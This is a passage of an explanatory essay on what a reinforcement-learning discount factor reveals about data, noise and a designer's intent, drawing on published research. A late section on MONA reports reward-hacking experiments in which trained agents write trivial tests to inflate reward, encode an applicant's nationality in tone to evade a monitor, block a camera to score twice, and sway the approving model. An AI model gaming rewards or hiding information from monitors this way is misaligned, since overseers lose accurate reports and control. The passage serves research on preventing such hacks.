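2. Errors build up along a plan, but discounting shrinks the later ones, so the error in a policy's value is at most 1/(1−γ) times the largest error in a one-step prediction.
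3. Each one-step prediction is an average of n samples between 0 and R_max/(1−γ). Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average is likely to stray from the truth. The limit has to hold for every state, action and policy in the set at once, which puts their numbers inside the logarithm.

The loss from estimation error rises with γ and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the amount of data. The sum of this loss and the loss from planning with a discount below γ_eval can therefore be smallest at a discount between 0 and γ_eval, and this discount rises as n grows.

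This version assumes that the planner knows the rewards. For estimated rewards, Jiang and colleagues prove a similar bound that replaces the number of policies with Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a set of functions fits random noise. They don't prove that this complexity rises with γ, but it did on average in 10,000 random tasks.

### Experiments on random tasks

To test the prediction, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action could lead to 5 of the 10 states, with random probabilities. Average rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent saw them with a little noise. For each task, they created 1,000 datasets of each size (5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories), and each trajectory was ten random actions long. They then planned at eleven discounts from 0 to 0.99 and scored every policy in the true task at γ_eval = 0.99.

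In the task plotted as typical, the planning loss fell as γ rose from zero, reached its minimum below 0.99, and then rose again. Averaged over all tasks, the best γ was between about 0.4 and 0.65, and it was higher for larger datasets. Even with 50 trajectories, it stayed far below 0.99. The best γ and dataset size were positively correlated in almost every task, but the correlations were modest, at most about 0.6.

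A related experiment shows that the cause is overfitting. Jiang and colleagues found that as γ increased up to 0.99, policies kept improving when scored in the estimated model, but improved and then got worse when scored in the true task. Arumugam and colleagues found the same U-shape when they repeated the main experiment with noise-free rewards.

A planner can also have a perfect simulator but too little time to use it. Jiang and colleagues tested this on RockSample, a benchmark in which a simulated rover searches for valuable rocks with an unreliable sensor. Their tree-search planner, UCT, ran 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated trajectories before each decision. Although episodes typically last hundreds of steps, planning to an intermediate depth of fewer than 20 steps always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations. So the amount of computation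 affects the quality of the plan, and a short horizon can reflect limited computation as well as limited data.

Jiang and colleagues tried cross-validation as a way to choose γ without access to the true task. They split the data into three parts, planned on a model built from two of them, and scored the policy at γ_eval in a model built from the third, rotating the parts. No fixed discount among 0.3, 0.6 and 0.99 was best for every dataset size, but cross-validation came close to the best of them at each size. The method is weaker when data are very scarce, because the model used for scoring is then poor too and can give a short-sighted policy too high a score.

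Jiang and colleagues suspect that practitioners often choose discounts this way. If so, the designer doesn't need an opinion about data quality, because the data and the search determine γ.

### Why the bound gives no scale

The experiment's results show why we cannot infer roughly how many samples a designer had by finding the n for which the bound is smallest at the designer's γ.

Five trajectories of ten steps give 50 samples, or 2.5 for each of the 20 state-action pairs. Fifty trajectories give 25 per pair. The table uses these values with δ = 0.05 and sets the number of policies to 1, which makes the bound as small as possible.

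| γ | Horizon cost | Estimation cost, 5 trajectories | Estimation cost, 50 trajectories | Bound, 5 trajectories | Bound, 50 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 101.3 | 99.7 |
| 0.5 | 98 | 9.3 | 2.9 | 107.3 | 100.9 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 231 | 73 | 321 | 163 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 23,125 | 7,313 | 23,125 | 7,313 |

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ_eval = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100. The bound exceeds 100 almost everywhere in the table, and its lowest value is 99.7, so it excludes almost no possible losses. Jiang and colleagues measured losses below about 5 in their typical task. Their bound for estimated rewards, which fits the experiment better, exceeds 100 at every γ for these sample sizes.

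The discount that minimizes the bound is no better a guide. Under the table's assumptions, the bound is smallest at γ = 0 whenever there are fewer than about 54 samples per combination, but the best discounts in the experiment were around 0.5. Someone who used the bound to work backwards from γ = 0.5 would infer more than 200 samples per combination, when there were between 2.5 and 25. According to Arumugam and colleagues, the bound isn't smallest at the full 0.99 until there are more than 900,000 samples per combination.

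Later work is also cautious about the bound. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, use a bound of the same form only as a rough guide for raising γ over time, and warn that the true loss may have a different shape. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, call the earlier bounds loose because they ignore the structure of the task. The theorem is good evidence that more data favour a higher γ, but we can't use it to infer an amount of data from a given γ.

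### A lower discount as a penalty on large values

Many programs never build a model. They learn a value function directly from experience, and a lower discount can regularise them too. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly what it does in temporal-difference learning, a family of methods that adjust the value of each state towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. In the simplest member of the family, one step changes the parameters θ by

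α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)] × ∇V(s)

where α is the learning rate, r the reward, s the current state, s′ the next one, and ∇V(s) the direction in which θ must move to raise V(s).

Amit and colleagues prove that a program with γ below γ_eval goes through exactly the same sequence of parameters as one that uses γ_eval with three changes. The second program adds the penalty λV(s)² to its training objective, with

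λ = (γ_eval − γ)/(2γ)

and it multiplies all rewards by γ_eval/γ and the learning rate by γ/γ_eval. The proof only rearranges the formula for the step. For γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the penalty weight λ is 0.05, rewards grow by 10 percent and the learning rate shrinks by about 9 percent. At γ = 0.5 the weight is 0.49.

The penalty pulls value estimates towards zero, so a few lucky rewards inflate a state's estimated value less. Because the penalty is equivalent to a lower discount, an observer can't tell from the learned values which one the designer used. Training with γ = 0.99 and a penalty on squared values may be the same as training with γ = 0.9 and no penalty, once rewards and learning rates are adjusted. A reader who looks only at γ would wrongly think that the designers disagreed.

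The penalty on each state is proportional to how often that state appears in the data, so a state that never appears receives none. Amit and colleagues therefore expected a lower discount to help less when the data cover the states unevenly.

#### Results on grids and simulated robots

One test of this used random 4 × 4 grids where some moves often fail and one square has a high reward. The program had to estimate the value of moving at random, with γ_eval = 0.99. A lower γ gave much better estimates when there were few trajectories. Penalising squared parameters (L₂ regularisation) helped about as much.

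With 400 samples in each dataset, a lower discount and the ordinary penalty both helped most when the samples covered the grid evenly. Amit and colleagues had predicted this only for the discount.

Amit and colleagues also found that a lower discount helped more when the task had a longer mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before the agent's position no longer depends on where it started. They kept the data at two trajectories of 50 steps as they lengthened the mixing time. In a slowly mixing task, nearby steps visit much the same states, so 100 steps contain less information than they would in a fast one. A designer may therefore have known less about a task than the number of samples suggests.

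The robot experiments used the physics simulator MuJoCo and TD3, an actor-critic algorithm, with at most 200,000 steps of experience. The score was total undiscounted reward. With the full amount of experience, discounts around 0.99 did best. With less, lower discounts were generally better. Amit and colleagues give the example of 0.8 on a four-legged robot. But they recommend searching for the discount separately for each task and amount of data, because the robots differed so much.

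These results are harder to interpret than the ones on random tasks. In a deep learning system, a lower discount also changes training stability and the noise in the learning signal, and the experiments don't separate these changes from the discount's effect on overfitting.

### One discount for well-known and little-known states

A designer with uneven data would presumably want to trust the model where there are many observations and distrust it where there are few, but a single γ doesn't allow this. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) shows this for planning in an estimated model, extending a result from *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization* (2023).

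They compare a planner that lowers its discount from γ_eval to γ with one that keeps γ_eval and alters the model. In the altered model there is a chance

ε = (γ_eval − γ)/γ_eval

at every step that the next state comes from a fixed lottery, the same for all states and actions. Since the lottery ignores what the agent does, it adds the same constant to the value of every action and doesn't affect which is best. Otherwise the model works as before, which amounts to multiplying the discount by 1 − ε. Both planners therefore choose the same policy.

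For γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, ε is about 9 percent, so the planner behaves as if one step in eleven did not depend on its action.

In statistical terms, the lottery is a prior, an initial belief that the planner mixes with the data. A normal prior counts as a fixed number of imaginary observations, so it matters less as real ones arrive. The prior that matches a lower discount counts as

(γ_eval − γ)/γ × (number of real observations)

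In the example, an action with 200 observations gets 20 imaginary ones, and an action with 5 gets half of one. The planner gives both estimates 9 percent less weight, although the one based on 200 observations is far more reliable.

Rathnam and colleagues compared a lower discount with a prior of fixed size on three small tasks. The fixed prior generally led to better policies on random tasks like those of Jiang and colleagues and on River Swim, in which an agent must swim against a current to reach a large reward. On a grid task, the two methods did about equally well. In River Swim, a separate prior for each action can do better still. It lets an expert encode the knowledge that one action usually moves the agent left and the other right, which no discount can express.

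As a remedy, Rathnam and colleagues calculate a separate ε for each state and action and shrink it as observations accumulate. In a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours, this method required no search, and its loss was close to the lowest of any setting. A designer who uses it can leave γ at γ_eval even with very little data.

Arumugam and colleagues tested another alternative, in which the planner assumes that the agent will sometimes act at random. This makes it harder for a plan to exploit small errors in the model. The loss curve was almost a mirror image of the curve for γ. An intermediate amount of randomness worked best, and the best amount fell as the data increased. A high discount factor is therefore weak evidence of good data unless the observer knows which other regularisers the designer used.

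### The same data, a different best discount

Two designers with equally large datasets may still need different discounts, because some tasks punish short-sightedness more than others. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, study this with accurate models, so that data play no part. Lefebvre and Durand restate one of their bounds, which depends on two properties of the task:

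- The value-function variation κ is the largest difference in value between two states under the best policy at γ.
- The action variation d is the largest difference that a choice of action can make to the odds of the next state. It runs from 0, when actions have no influence on the next state, to 2, when two actions lead to entirely different states.

The loss from planning at γ with an accurate model is at most

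(d/2) × κ × (γ* − γ) / [(1 − γ*)(1 − γ*(1 − d/2))]

where γ* is the Blackwell discount, the point above which raising the discount no longer changes the best policy. In the bus task it is about 0.61. If d or κ is zero, a short horizon costs nothing. An online shop whose recommendations today don't affect what customers want tomorrow can set γ = 0 even with unlimited data.

In the bus task, d has its maximum value of 2, because replacing a worn engine always leads to a different state from keeping it. An observer who doesn't know how much actions matter could easily mistake the shop's γ of 0 for a sign of scarce data.

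Lefebvre and Durand also extend the analysis to estimated models. In their bound, the same two properties affect the loss from model errors, so structure can't be treated as a separate correction to an estimate of data quality.

#### When the agent can't see the whole state

Poor sensors can lower the best discount too. If the bus manager had no mileage records and couldn't tell good engines from worn ones, planning to replace only the worn ones would be pointless. Lefebvre and Durand prove that merging states into coarser observations can't increase the action variation, which usually shrinks. The agent has less control over what it will see next, so it tends to gain less from looking ahead.

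The experimenters generated 10,000 random tasks with 10 states each and merged the states into 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 observations. The Blackwell discount tended to fall as the observations became coarser. With a single observation, the agent learns nothing about where it is, and γ = 0 was enough to find the best policy. The experimenters calculated the merged models exactly, so there was no estimation error.

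Another experiment used PPO to train agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, at discounts from 0 to 0.98 and with different amounts of sensor noise. Without noise, the highest discount earned the most reward. With moderate noise, a lower discount could earn more. With heavy noise, the agents failed at every discount. The experiment covers one simple task with ten trained agents per setting, so it shows that the effect can occur in deep reinforcement learning but gives little evidence of how common it is.

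#### When the designer knows more than the data show

Khetarpal and colleagues studied an agent that faces a series of related tasks. The agent received only five samples per state-action pair for each new task, but it could combine them with an average over earlier tasks. The best γ was below 0.5 early on and above 0.7 after 15 closely related tasks, although the amount of data per task had not changed. When the tasks had little in common, the best γ stayed around 0.5.

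An engineer who has built ten similar robots has this kind of advantage when building the eleventh. The engineer's discount factor would seem surprisingly high to anyone who looked only at the latest dataset.

### Reading data quality from a lowered discount

Suppose a company publishes two versions of a warehouse robot's planner, the earlier with γ = 0.8 and the later with γ = 0.95. It is reasonable to guess that the company collected more data in between if both versions do the same job with the same sensors, algorithm, computing budget and other regularisers, and if the company tuned γ each time for performance at the same evaluation discount. The experiments on random tasks support the direction of this inference, but the correlations are modest, so a single pair of versions could be an exception. The experiments don't show how much data the company added.

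If the company also evaluates the robot at a discount of 0.8, planning at 0.8 isn't regularisation. If it evaluates the robot at 0.99, planning at 0.8 means the company either wanted to save computation or found that longer plans did worse in practice. Test results at several discounts would distinguish these two reasons. A planner limited only by computation should improve, or at least not get worse, as γ rises towards 0.99, while one with a poor model should show the U-shape.

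Tuning may not determine a single best discount. Jiang and colleagues point out that a range of discounts usually gives the same lowest loss, and that it is natural to pick the smallest because it needs the least computation. A designer who picks the smallest and one who picks the largest could publish very different discounts for the same data and policy.

A discount factor of zero is particularly ambiguous. Rathnam and colleagues note that very low or zero discount factors are common in mobile health, medicine and education, especially when data are scarce. If a health app ignores the future when it decides whether to send a reminder, its designers may think that today's reminder has no effect on tomorrow's behaviour. Or they may expect an effect, such as users growing tired of reminders, but have too few users to estimate it. To tell which, an observer would need to know the designers'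 reasoning or see whether they raise γ once they have more users.

A designer with an accurate simulator and almost unlimited experience may still lower γ because returns over long horizons are noisy and credit assignment is hard.

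## What a discount says about trust in long-range credit assignment

A simulator can supply plenty of experience, but each policy update uses only a limited batch. Within a batch, luck and other actions obscure the effect of any one action. A higher γ adds more of this noise to the return.

### How noise grows with the horizon

Suppose a program receives a reward at every step, and each reward contains independent random noise with a variance of 1. Discounting multiplies the noise k steps ahead by γᵏ and its variance by γ²ᵏ, so the variance of the whole return is

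1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1−γ²)

Now suppose that one particular action raises the reward ten steps later by 1. This effect adds γ¹⁰ to the return. The program can reduce the noise by averaging over many runs, and the noise in the average is as large as the effect after

n = 1/[γ²⁰(1−γ²)]

runs. To detect the effect reliably, it needs several times as many.

| γ | Variance of the return | Size of the effect in the return | Runs until noise equals effect |
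|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.001 | 1.4 million |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.35 | 43 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 0.60 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.90 | 61 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 0.99 | 510 |

A low γ shrinks a delayed effect almost to nothing, and a high γ lets in so much noise that the effect is hard to detect. If the effect takes k steps to appear, the best γ is √(k/(k+1)), which has an effective horizon of about 2k steps. For a delay of 10 steps, the best γ is about 0.953 and the effective horizon is about 21 steps. A designer who chose γ this way would reveal how long they expect an action's consequences to take to appear, but not how long the task lasts.

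The variance is often higher than this, because one lucky event can raise many later rewards. If the noise is perfectly correlated across rewards, the variance is 1/(1−γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99. When Nguyen and colleagues ran a fixed policy thousands of times on their algorithm-tuning task, the variance of the return stayed around 20 at γ = 0.99 but grew exponentially at γ = 1.

A learned value function reduces this noise by replacing all the rewards after the next one with an estimate. But errors in one estimate carry over into others and, as in planning, can add up to 1/(1−γ) times the error in a single update.

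The values also grow with γ, but the differences between actions may hardly change. In the bus task, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the value of a low-mileage engine from 5.3 to 50.3, but the advantage of replacing a worn engine over keeping it one more period rises only from 0.23 to 0.29. A 1 percent error in the values is harmless at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.99 it exceeds the difference the manager needs to detect.

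### Two parameters that shorten the future

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) defines the task without a discount. The goal is to maximize expected total reward, and γ appears only in the algorithm, where it reduces variance but adds some bias. Neither impatience nor hazard is therefore the reason for the γ in that work.

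The algorithm adjusts the policy according to each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average choice in the same state. It estimates the advantage from residuals:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

This is the bracket from the temporal-difference update, and it measures how much the outcome of one step differs from the value estimate. With the bus task's exact values at γ = 0.9, keeping a low-mileage engine gives a residual of +0.47 if the engine stays in good condition and −0.47 if it wears out. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the residual averages zero, as it should, because the policy always keeps such an engine.

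When V is exact, one residual is enough and later ones add only luck. But suppose the program has learned nothing yet and V is zero everywhere. The residual is then just the immediate reward, so replacing a worn engine (−0.5) looks worse than keeping it (0.2), and only later rewards can correct the mistake. Generalised advantage estimation therefore adds later residuals with shrinking weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

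The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, only the first residual counts. At λ = 1, the intermediate value estimates cancel, leaving the full discounted return minus V(sₜ). This difference is noisy, but it doesn't depend on the accuracy of later value estimates.

Both parameters reduce the influence of distant events, but a γ below 1 biases the result even when V is exact, because it removes distant rewards from what V is supposed to predict. A λ below 1 biases the result only when V is inaccurate. Schulman and colleagues think this is why the best λ in their experiments was much lower than the best γ.

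The response function measures how much an action changes the expected reward l steps later. If this change fades within about 1/(1−γ) steps, discounting with a low γ loses little. In this framework, γ reflects a belief about how long a single action's effects last.

The experiments fit this reading. A simulated two-legged robot learned to walk best with γ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99. The robot made 100 decisions per second, so these values of γ gave an effective horizon of one to two seconds, although an episode could last 20 seconds. Presumably a leg movement matters for only a second or two, until the robot recovers its balance or falls.

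#### Reading γ without λ

Residuals much more than 1/(1−γλ) steps ahead have little direct influence on the update. The table compares this cut-off with the effective horizon.

| γ | λ | Effective horizon (steps) | Cut-off for residuals (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 100 | 17 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.95 | infinite | 20 |

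The designers of the two settings with γ = 0.99 make different assumptions, which the discount factor alone doesn't show. The designer with λ = 1 relies on observed returns over about 100 steps, while the one with λ = 0.95 relies on the value function for everything beyond about 17. Although the first and last rows have the same cut-off, rewards 200 steps away hardly count with γ = 0.95 but count in full with γ = 1, provided the value function has learned to predict them.

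OpenAI Five is an extreme case. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, it used λ = 0.95, so its cut-off was about 20 steps, or 2.7 seconds of play, while its discount had a horizon of minutes. Its designers trusted the value function to predict which positions lead to a win.

### Where a longer horizon stops helping

In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) measured how high γ can go before learning breaks down. They used TD3, the actor-critic algorithm that Amit and colleagues used in their robot experiments, to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, and the score was total undiscounted reward. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs. The last column shows the results of Tessler and Mannor's own method, which also learns a new reward function.

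| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | TD3 | TD3 with learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 523 ± 66 | 970 ± 253 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 678 ± 6 | 2,266 ± 730 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 1,912 ± 654 | 2,996 ± 617 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3,190 ± 246 | 3,405 ± 141 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 3,120 ± 106 | 3,161 ± 73 |
| 1 | infinite | 1,474 ± 608 | 1,331 ± 31 |

In Tessler and Mannor's experiments, performance clearly collapsed at γ = 1, where even the best run scored only 2,682. The scores at 0.99 and 0.995 are too close to separate with five runs each, so the results don't fully support their conclusion that performance degrades once γ exceeds 0.99. As in the PPO experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the best discount was below 1, the value that matches the score.

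Their remedy leaves γ low and changes the rewards. The program compares stretches of past experience and learns a reward function whose discounted sums rank those stretches in the same order as their true undiscounted totals. This helped most at short horizons, more than tripling the average score at γ = 0.97. It did not reduce the instability at γ = 1.

We can't infer a horizon from γ without also looking at the rewards, because the rewards can cancel the discount. If the reward at step t is r/γᵗ instead of r, the discounted total equals the undiscounted total of the original rewards. For example, a program with γ = 0.9 maximises the undiscounted total if its rewards are scaled up by a further 11 percent or so at each step.

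Nguyen and colleagues found that even a small change to the rewards can affect which discount works best. With the original rewards, the average running time of DDQN's searches relative to problem size, on the largest problems in these experiments, was 6.0 at γ = 1 and 8.6 at γ = 0.99. When they subtracted a constant from every reward to make the agent explore more, γ = 0.99 did better, at 6.0 compared with 6.3 for γ = 1.

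Their explanation is that adding a constant b to every reward shifts all the values by b/(1−γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. This explanation may be incomplete, because the network's updates didn't explode as the formula implies they should. But both experiments used the same task and algorithm, so neither can account for the change in the best γ.

PPO had not benefited from γ = 1, and lowering λ to control the noise didn't help either. The experimenters finally let an automatic search choose PPO's settings. The resulting values, γ = 0.986 and λ = 0.705, made training steadier but improved the final policy only on the smallest problems. Like values chosen by cross-validation, these needn't reflect anyone's opinion.

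### Discounts that change during training

A designer's trust in an algorithm can grow as the agent improves. The designers of OpenAI Five took an agent trained at an effective horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training at longer ones. They started from a trained agent because they expected only skilled players to plan over long ranges. Longer horizons raised the win rate against the original agent, with diminishing returns, up to the longest horizon they tried, which was between 6 and 12 minutes.

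OpenAI later trained a second agent from scratch in the finished environment. Its horizon began at 180 seconds and was raised to 360 after about 20 days. They planned to raise it again to 840 seconds, the final setting of OpenAI Five, but stopped because the new agent had already reached the older one's skill. At 0.133 seconds per step, 840 seconds is 6,300 steps. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives the matching γ of 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984, and explains the high value as a way to favour destroying towers and winning over short-term gains such as kills.

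Someone looking at the discount factor would infer a horizon of 3 minutes from the first day's setting and 14 minutes from the final one, though a Dota 2 game lasts about 45 minutes in both cases. The change reflects what the agent could learn at each stage and, in part, trial and error. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the designers changed settings when progress stalled and kept the changes that worked, and it doesn't claim that the results were optimal.

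Computing power probably helped too. OpenAI Five used batches of up to 2.9 million steps, compared with 50,000 for Schulman and colleagues' two-legged robot. Larger batches average out more noise, so a team with more hardware can use a higher γ for the same algorithm and task.

#### Letting the program choose

Some methods adjust γ automatically. In meta-gradient learning, as Tessler and Mannor describe it, the agent trains with one discount while a second procedure adjusts that discount to improve results measured with an outer discount of 0.99. The designer still sets the outer discount by hand, so that is the value to examine for the designer's intentions.

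In their 2026 work, Samiei and colleagues built a program that learns, in parallel, a value function for each of the ten discounts they had compared. A small network weights these value functions according to the current state, and the program trains this network on undiscounted prediction errors. The researchers switched to the next of their three grid-world tasks every 4,000 episodes, ending with the one in which a large reward vanishes.

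The agents adapted to each switch and earned 36 to 40 points per episode. On the last task, some runs gave the most weight to 0.992, the best single discount, or to one of the next best. Five others settled on discounts that do clearly worse when used alone. These five still collected the large reward every time, but they collected the small ones less consistently. The experimenters suspect that the mixture captures something about the task that no single discount does. Since the runs differed only in their random seeds, the discount such a program settles on is weak evidence even about the task.

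### A short horizon with a good guess

A designer who already has a good idea of what each state is worth can pass it on and let the program look only a short way ahead. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, call such a guess a heuristic, h(s). It may come from expert knowledge, recorded demonstrations or older data. The program then trains with a changed reward and a lower discount:

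new reward = r + (1−m) × γ × E[h(s′)]

new discount = m × γ

where s′ is the next state and m is a number between 0 and 1. (The paper writes m as λ, but it has nothing to do with the λ of advantage estimation.) At m = 1 the task is unchanged. At m = 0 the new discount is zero, and the guess supplies all the information about the future.

Suppose the bus manager uses m = 0, with the exact values at γ = 0.9 as the guess. For a worn engine, the new rewards are

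replace: −0.5 + 0.9 × 5.34 = 4.31

keep: 0.2 + 0.9 × 4.31 = 4.08

A program with a discount of zero therefore replaces the engine, just as the best long-term policy does. A low-mileage engine is actually worth 1.03 more than a worn one, but the program would still choose replacement as long as the manager guessed a difference of at least 0.78.

Cheng and colleagues tested heuristics on a chain of ten states in which the best policy at γ = 0.9 always moves right. When they halved the discount to 0.45 without a heuristic, the agent became short-sighted and chose badly. It still failed when they used the short-sighted policy's value function as a heuristic, but it found the best policy when they used the value function of random movement. Random movement earns even less from the starting state than the short-sighted policy does, but its values rise from left to right along the chain. A heuristic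 can therefore help even if its values are quite inaccurate, as long as it ranks the states well.

A bad guess would do lasting damage if m stayed low, so the method raises m as the program gains experience. The program gradually relies less on the heuristic and more on its own long-range learning. Cheng and colleagues report that this sped up several learning algorithms on simulated robots and procedurally generated games.

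"Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning" treats a lowered guidance discount as a special case of its method, in which the heuristic, an estimate of long-term value, is zero everywhere. Two designers who both train at γ = 0.45 may therefore have opposite reasons. One has too little data to trust a long horizon, and the other knows so much about long-term value that the program doesn't need one. The reward function shows the difference, because the second designer's rewards include a term for how good the next state is.

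### One reward for a whole answer

Reinforcement learning on language models usually uses γ = 1, which seems to be the other extreme. The first token of a 5,000-token answer gets as much credit for the final reward as the last, which looks like complete trust in long-range credit assignment.

But if the only reward comes at the end, the return is the same from every token, so an algorithm without a value function gives all the tokens equal credit. In a correct proof, the decisive idea gets the same reinforcement as a filler word, and only averaging over many answers can separate them.

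A single final reward also avoids the build-up of noise described earlier. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the variance of the return is at most 0.25, however long the answer. Long answers still make credit assignment harder, because more tokens share the same reward. Lowering γ wouldn't solve this, because it would give more credit to later tokens, and the decisive idea may come early. A designer can therefore choose γ = 1 and still doubt that the algorithm can tell useful tokens from useless ones.

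If the algorithm does have a value function, λ matters again. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, a prediction error at the end of the answer counts at only 0.6 percent of its full weight for a token 100 tokens earlier, so almost all the credit for tokens that far back has to come through the value function. With λ = 1, the final reward counts in full for every token.

For agents that work over many turns, such as a model that repeatedly runs code and reads the output, a designer might apply the discount once per turn instead of once per token. Suppose an agent takes ten turns of 500 tokens each, with a discount of 0.95 per turn. At the first turn, a reward for the last turn is discounted to 63 percent of its value. Discounting at the same rate per token would require a γ of about 0.9999, while a γ of 0.95 per token would reduce the reward to almost nothing. An observer therefore has to know what the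 designer counted as a step to interpret the discount. The designer may also discount between turns but not within them, so a single training run can have two discounts.

### Short horizons as a safeguard

The designers considered so far would generally welcome a longer horizon if the algorithm could handle it. Others may worry about what the algorithm would learn from a long horizon even if it handled it perfectly. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Some hacks take several steps, and a long horizon gives the agent a reason to take the first one. For example, an agent may weaken a test so that it can benefit from the weakness later.

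MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent learns to maximise

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later on. Rewards from later steps don't count, which is equivalent to γ = 0. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is a good idea.

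Farquhar and colleagues use a causal model to prove that such an agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a bad action look good to a human rater. A low but nonzero discount factor doesn't give the same protection. At γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps away still has a weight of about one in a thousand, so a large enough reward could make it worthwhile to set up a hack.

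#### Two experiments with language models

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model rewarded tests for being correct, but ignored how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests it hadn't seen. MONA used the same rewards but didn't credit the test-writing step with the reward for the code. The model's measured reward was lower, but its code was better.

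The experimenters had to prompt the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. They think this affected learning in subtle ways, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a model without that prompt.

In the other experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The experimenters built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning avoided the penalties but hid the information in its tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. Its accuracy dropped sharply when the experimenters swapped the nationalities. The MONA model's accuracy didn't change, and was about as high as possible without using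 nationality.

#### When credit assignment is perfect

A third experiment separates noisy credit from harmful credit, which these results can't do alone because both models learned from noisy samples. An agent in a small grid must push a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice.

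The experimenters computed the policies by value iteration, which calculates the consequences of every action exactly, so sampling noise did not affect the results. With accurate approval, the agent with a one-step horizon pushed in one box as intended, while agents with long enough horizons blocked the camera. When the experimenters made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with very noisy approval, the agent still performed well at some intermediate horizon without blocking the camera.

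Even with an exact model, planning at the full evaluation discount is harmless only if the reward measures what the designer wants. In the camera task it doesn't, so accurate long-range credit assignment makes the agent better at earning reward without doing what the designer wants.

#### Costs and limits

The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In a variant of the loan experiment, the experimenters based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model. The agent soon learned to influence the copy's decisions through the tone of its own summaries, and the hack returned even though γ was effectively zero. The discount alone therefore doesn't show whether the safeguard works, because delayed outcomes can still enter through the reward.

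MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. MONA also prevents the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Because of this drawback, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They intended it for much more capable systems, whose plans people might be unable to check.

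#### Telling the two kinds of distrust apart

Farquhar and colleagues note that their method, MONA, is formally similar to the heuristic guidance of Cheng and colleagues. Both combine a short horizon with an extra reward for actions that look promising, so the configurations can be hard to tell apart. But Cheng and colleagues want to speed up learning, and their method restores the full horizon as data accumulate. A designer who uses MONA for safety would keep the horizon short even with unlimited data.

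Test results at several discounts also help show why a designer lowered γ. If the reason was noise, measured reward should be highest near the chosen value, as it was for Hopper. A designer who lowers γ for safety expects a longer horizon to earn more measured reward, but avoids it because some of that reward could come from hacks.

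## Discounts chosen by convention

The reasons for a discount given so far assume that the designer thought about γ. If the designer copied the value from an earlier paper or kept a software library's default, γ may not reflect any view of the task's length, the data or the algorithm.

### Ten papers on self-driving cars

Research on autonomous driving makes it easy to check whether designers fit γ to the task, because the timing of braking, turning and overtaking is much the same in every study. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 publications that apply reinforcement learning to driving. It documents ten of them in detail, using correspondence with the researchers to fill in missing information. The table lists the ten by effective horizon, calculated from γ and the time step.

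| Driving task | γ | Time step | Effective horizon | What ends an episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City driving (CIRL) | 0.9 | 0.1 s | 1 s | Goal, collision, time limit |
| Racing in a video game | 0.99 | 0.033 s | 3.3 s | No progress, leaving the road, wrong direction |
| City driving (CARLA) | 0.99 (suspected) | 0.1 s (inferred) | 10 s | Goal, collision, time limit |
| City driving along a computed route | 0.99 | 0.1 s | 10 s | Collision, red light, leaving the route, needless stop |
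| Crossing intersections with blocked views | 0.99 | 0.2 s | 20 s | Goal, collision, time limit |
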